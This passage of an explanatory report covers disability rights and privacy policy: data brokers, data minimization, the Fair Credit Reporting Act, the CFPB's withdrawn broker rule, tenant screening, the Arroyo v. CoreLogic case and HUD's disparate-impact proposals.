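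Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, and the obligations include meaningful human review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules. The state's attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding. For disabled applicants, the worry is instead that early enforcement would probably miss a tool that marks down a stammer, because this usually happens without anyone intending it.

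## What does she want done about personal data, data brokers and tenant screening?

Shetty wants the law to limit how much personal data companies collect and pass on, because she thinks many people have no real way to refuse. She told journalists at the National Press Foundation in November 2022 that people can have the benefits of a technology or protect their privacy, "but you can't do both". Some people lose more than others by refusing. Without internet-connected lamps, for example, someone who can't easily reach a light switch may have to wait for a carer.

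Shetty said data brokers, which collect personal data and sell or share it, can get location or health data from dating apps such as Grindr, the family safety app Life360, Muslim prayer apps, weather apps and mobile games. She also worried that mental health services such as BetterHelp, Talkspace and Crisis Text Line might profit from what they know about their users. She added that employers collect health data through wellness programmes whose diet and exercise goals some disabled workers can't meet.

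CDT sent federal agencies three sets of comments on these subjects in 2023, none of them credited to a named author. Its July comments on data brokers, sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), support several of her examples. One broker, Outlogic, reportedly gathered location data from Life360 and from several prayer and dating apps, and sold it to buyers that included military contractors. Researchers at Duke University found brokers selling lists of people under titles such as "Anxiety Sufferers". The trade is therefore well documented, but its link to discrimination is less so, because CDT identifies nobody who lost a job or a home after an app passed on their health data.

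### Data minimization and the privacy bills

On the CSIS podcast, Shetty argued that companies should share no more data than they need to provide the service a person signed up for. A weather app, for example, needs its user's rough location to give a forecast, but it doesn't need to keep or sell a month of the user's movements. Under a data minimization rule, the sale would be unlawful even if the user had clicked "agree".

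She thought some data should never be shared this way. Her example was a nonprofit mental health service, probably Crisis Text Line, that gave user data to its for-profit spin-off to train customer service technology. People had contacted the service "at a very vulnerable moment" and would not have expected that.

The podcast's host asked whether privacy law could reduce disability discrimination, and mentioned the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill then before Congress. The host said it would ban companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate on the basis of disability, and would allow outside assessments of large companies. Shetty replied that privacy protections "absolutely could make a huge difference", and talked about data minimization and about checking technologies before and during use. Her answer supports the bill's general approach, but she did not discuss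 its wording. Congress had passed neither that bill nor the later American Privacy Rights Act by 2025, when CDT sent a House committee its views on what a federal privacy law should contain.

In its March 2023 comments on privacy and civil rights, CDT describes a gap that such a law could fill. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers data held by doctors, insurers and the companies that support them, but not most health apps. It protects a diagnosis of depression in a doctor's file, but usually not when the patient types it into an app. CDT also worries about Verisk, a company that gathers data from smart home devices to help insurers judge risk. Insurers could use the data to raise premiums for disabled people who depend on those devices, although CDT cites no insurer that has done so.

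Data minimization could make it even harder for auditors to get data on disability, which Shetty says are already scarce. A law could make an exception for data that people volunteer for bias tests. Deciding what data a service needs is also hard, because a company that promises "personalised" recommendations can claim to need almost everything.

Even so, a minimization rule would probably protect people better than asking them to opt out. As CDT points out, most people don't know which brokers have their data, and a broker that deletes a file can get the same data again.

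### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) already sets strict rules for some companies that trade in personal data. It covers reports on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that others use to decide on matters such as credit, insurance, jobs and housing. Companies that regularly supply these reports, called consumer reporting agencies, may supply them only for purposes the law permits. They must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible, and must let people see and correct them.

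Shetty said on the podcast that the information in these reports can act as a proxy for disability, and that companies can draw it from people's online activity, location and purchases. But the companies that collect and share such data often deny being consumer reporting agencies, and if they are right, they have none of these duties.

The dispute is mostly about what the data are used for. The FCRA applies when a landlord buys a broker's file on someone's purchases and past addresses to vet that person, but the broker will say it doesn't apply when a shoe shop buys the same file to send advertisements. The difficult case is a broker that labels its files "for marketing only" while landlords keep buying them. CDT argues that the law also covers information a company can *expect* buyers to use for decisions such as tenant screening, so many brokers are already consumer reporting agencies.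 It asked the CFPB to make this clear and to confirm that brokers generally can't put health data in consumer reports.

The CFPB proposed a rule along these lines in December 2024. According to American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*, it would have treated data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, required them to get people's informed consent before selling their data, and given people the right to see and correct their files. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents consumer reporting agencies, objected that the CFPB was rewriting a law that only Congress can change, and that the rule would hinder law enforcement and fraud prevention. The second objection has some force, because many companies confirm a customer's identity with the name, address and Social Security number from a credit file. But it supports an exception for identity checks rather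 than a full exemption for data brokers.

In April 2025, CDT and seven other groups, several of them disability organisations, urged the CFPB to finish the rule. The CFPB withdrew it in May, saying it didn't fit the bureau's current interpretation of the FCRA, which it was revising. The statute hasn't changed, so people can still argue in court, case by case, that a broker is a consumer reporting agency.

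### Tenant screening

Data minimization would be less help to people whose problem is a court record, because the record is already public. CDT's May 2023 comments cover the companies that search credit, criminal and eviction records for landlords. CDT cites a survey of more than 1,100 landlords who managed their own screening, in which nearly 90 percent used income, job history and eviction records.

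CDT argues that an arrest record shows that someone had an encounter with the police, not that the person committed a crime. It can also be a proxy for disability, because some arrests result from how police respond to deaf people or people in a mental health crisis. Shetty made a similar point on the podcast, noting that landlords still used criminal history without a conviction after the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had advised against it.

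Eviction records have the same weakness. Screening companies copy them from free court indexes that list only the parties and the address. If a tenant withholds rent because the heating is broken and a judge dismisses the landlord's eviction case, the index still shows the case, and the next landlord may never learn how it ended. Some landlords also evict tenants after repeated police calls, so victims of domestic violence can get an eviction record for seeking help. Applicants can dispute errors, but this can take over a month, and by then the flat may be taken.

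So an arrest or an eviction filing doesn't prove fault, but it could still help landlords predict who will pay the rent and look after the property, which is mainly what they want to know. CDT calls these records poor predictors but gives no figures on how tenants who have them later behave. Its suggested alternative, recent rent and utility payments, is more convincing because it bears directly on whether someone can pay now. CDT warns that using other alternative data can lead to discrimination too. One lender, whose system took into account where borrowers had studied, charged graduates of minority-serving institutions more than other borrowers with the same income.

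### Arroyo v. CoreLogic

CDT's main example is Carmen Arroyo. In April 2016, she wanted to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail could live with her after his brain injury. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with software from CoreLogic. The on-site manager saw only that the software had found a criminal record, and WinnResidential turned him down.

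Arroyo asked both companies for an explanation. CoreLogic told her she needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, who lacked the mental capacity to grant one. She learned from WinnResidential in December that the record was a shoplifting charge. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in the following June, fourteen months after rejecting him.

Carmen Arroyo sued CoreLogic in 2018 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. Experts thought it was the first such case against a screening company instead of a landlord, according to The Markup (2020). CDT used the case to show how screening companies and landlords blame each other. CoreLogic said that landlords set the criteria and make the decisions, while WinnResidential, the property manager, had told a state agency that it trusted CoreLogic's reports and didn't know the facts behind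 them.

CoreLogic eventually won when the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held, in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (February 20, 2026), that it was not liable under either law. The court's account of the facts also differs from CDT's. CDT wrote that the shoplifting charge had ended in dismissal and that CoreLogic gave the landlord no details. According to the court, the charge was still pending when WinnResidential rejected Mikhail. CoreLogic's software showed all the details by default, but WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff because its executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the staff's decisions.

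Arroyo also argued under the Fair Housing Act that criminal screening shut out Hispanic applicants more than others. The trial judge ruled that the act didn't apply to CoreLogic. The appeals court disagreed, saying that the act exempts no class of defendant, but it held that CoreLogic hadn't directly caused the rejection. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how far back to look, and it made the final decision. This resembles the distinction in *Mobley* between a vendor that rejects applicants for an employer and the maker of a spreadsheet. A company that scores tenants by its own secret method could still be liable, since the landlord would control much less of the process.

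On the FCRA claim, the trial judge had awarded Arroyo $1,000 plus punitive damages because CoreLogic's demand for a power of attorney made it impossible for her to get the file. The appeals court reversed this because her copy of the court certificate giving her authority over Mikhail's affairs still had no visible seal after CoreLogic told her it needed one. CoreLogic has a fair point that strict identity checks stop strangers from getting people's files, but it took more than six months to tell her which document it would accept.

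The appeals court also threw out the claim of the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had sued alongside Arroyo. It held that an advocacy group can't sue just because it has spent money opposing a practice. The ruling will make it harder for such groups to bring cases that individual renters can't afford.

In its 2023 comments, CDT proposed new duties for screening companies and landlords, three of which relate directly to what happened to the Arroyos.

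| Proposed duty | Likely effect in the Arroyos' case |
| --- | --- |
| Screening companies must not disqualify people over charges without a conviction | Mikhail would probably have passed in April 2016 |
| Screening companies must explain disqualifying records to landlords | Almost none, because WinnResidential's managers could already see the details |
| Landlords must give reasons for every rejection | Arroyo might have learned of the charge months earlier, although the rejection letter never reached her |

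The ban on using charges would have helped most but is the hardest to justify in full. It would stop a screening company from disqualifying someone who is awaiting trial for arson, which a landlord could reasonably care about. CoreLogic's defenders can also point out that the FCRA expressly allows companies to report charges for up to seven years. An agency might therefore struggle to impose the ban by itself, and CDT asked the agencies to press Congress for a law restricting the use of criminal and eviction records. The duty to give reasons is easier to defend because it is a small burden on landlords and lets applicants correct mistakes or explain themselves.

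### HUD's disparate-impact rule

In July 2021, CDT joined other groups in asking HUD to extend its guidance on criminal records to eviction records and credit reports, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association. HUD has since moved in the opposite direction, proposing on January 14, 2026, to delete its rule on disparate impact in housing.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which opposes the change, explains the rule's three-step test. Suppose a landlord rejects anyone with an arrest in the past seven years. A rejected applicant must first show that this policy harms a protected group, such as disabled people, more than others. The landlord must then prove that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as safety. The applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful policy, perhaps one that counts only recent violent convictions, would serve that purpose too.

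People could still bring disparate impact claims under HUD's proposal. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD doesn't say these claims are legally invalid. The Supreme Court upheld them in 2015, and HUD wants to leave the details to the courts. In practice, the proposal would weaken enforcement. A complaint to HUD is cheaper than a lawsuit, and the National Consumer Law Center says HUD has already cut more than half the staff who investigate complaints.

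This matters a great deal to disabled renters. Disability accounted for 54.6 percent of more than 32,000 housing discrimination complaints in 2024, according to *NFHA strongly condemns HUD's rollback of rights for disabled residents* (Smith, 2026). Many disabled renters don't need the disparate-impact rule, because the Fair Housing Act separately requires reasonable accommodations. But a renter, like Ana in the hiring example, may not know enough to ask for an accommodation.

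The proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) proposed to remove similar provisions from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. HUD argued that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to make decisions by race and adds compliance costs. The August changes concern race, color and national origin, so disabled renters have more at stake in the January proposal. HUD took comments on the August changes until October, and there has been no sign of a final rule since. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. Renters in other states may have to rely more on private lawsuits.
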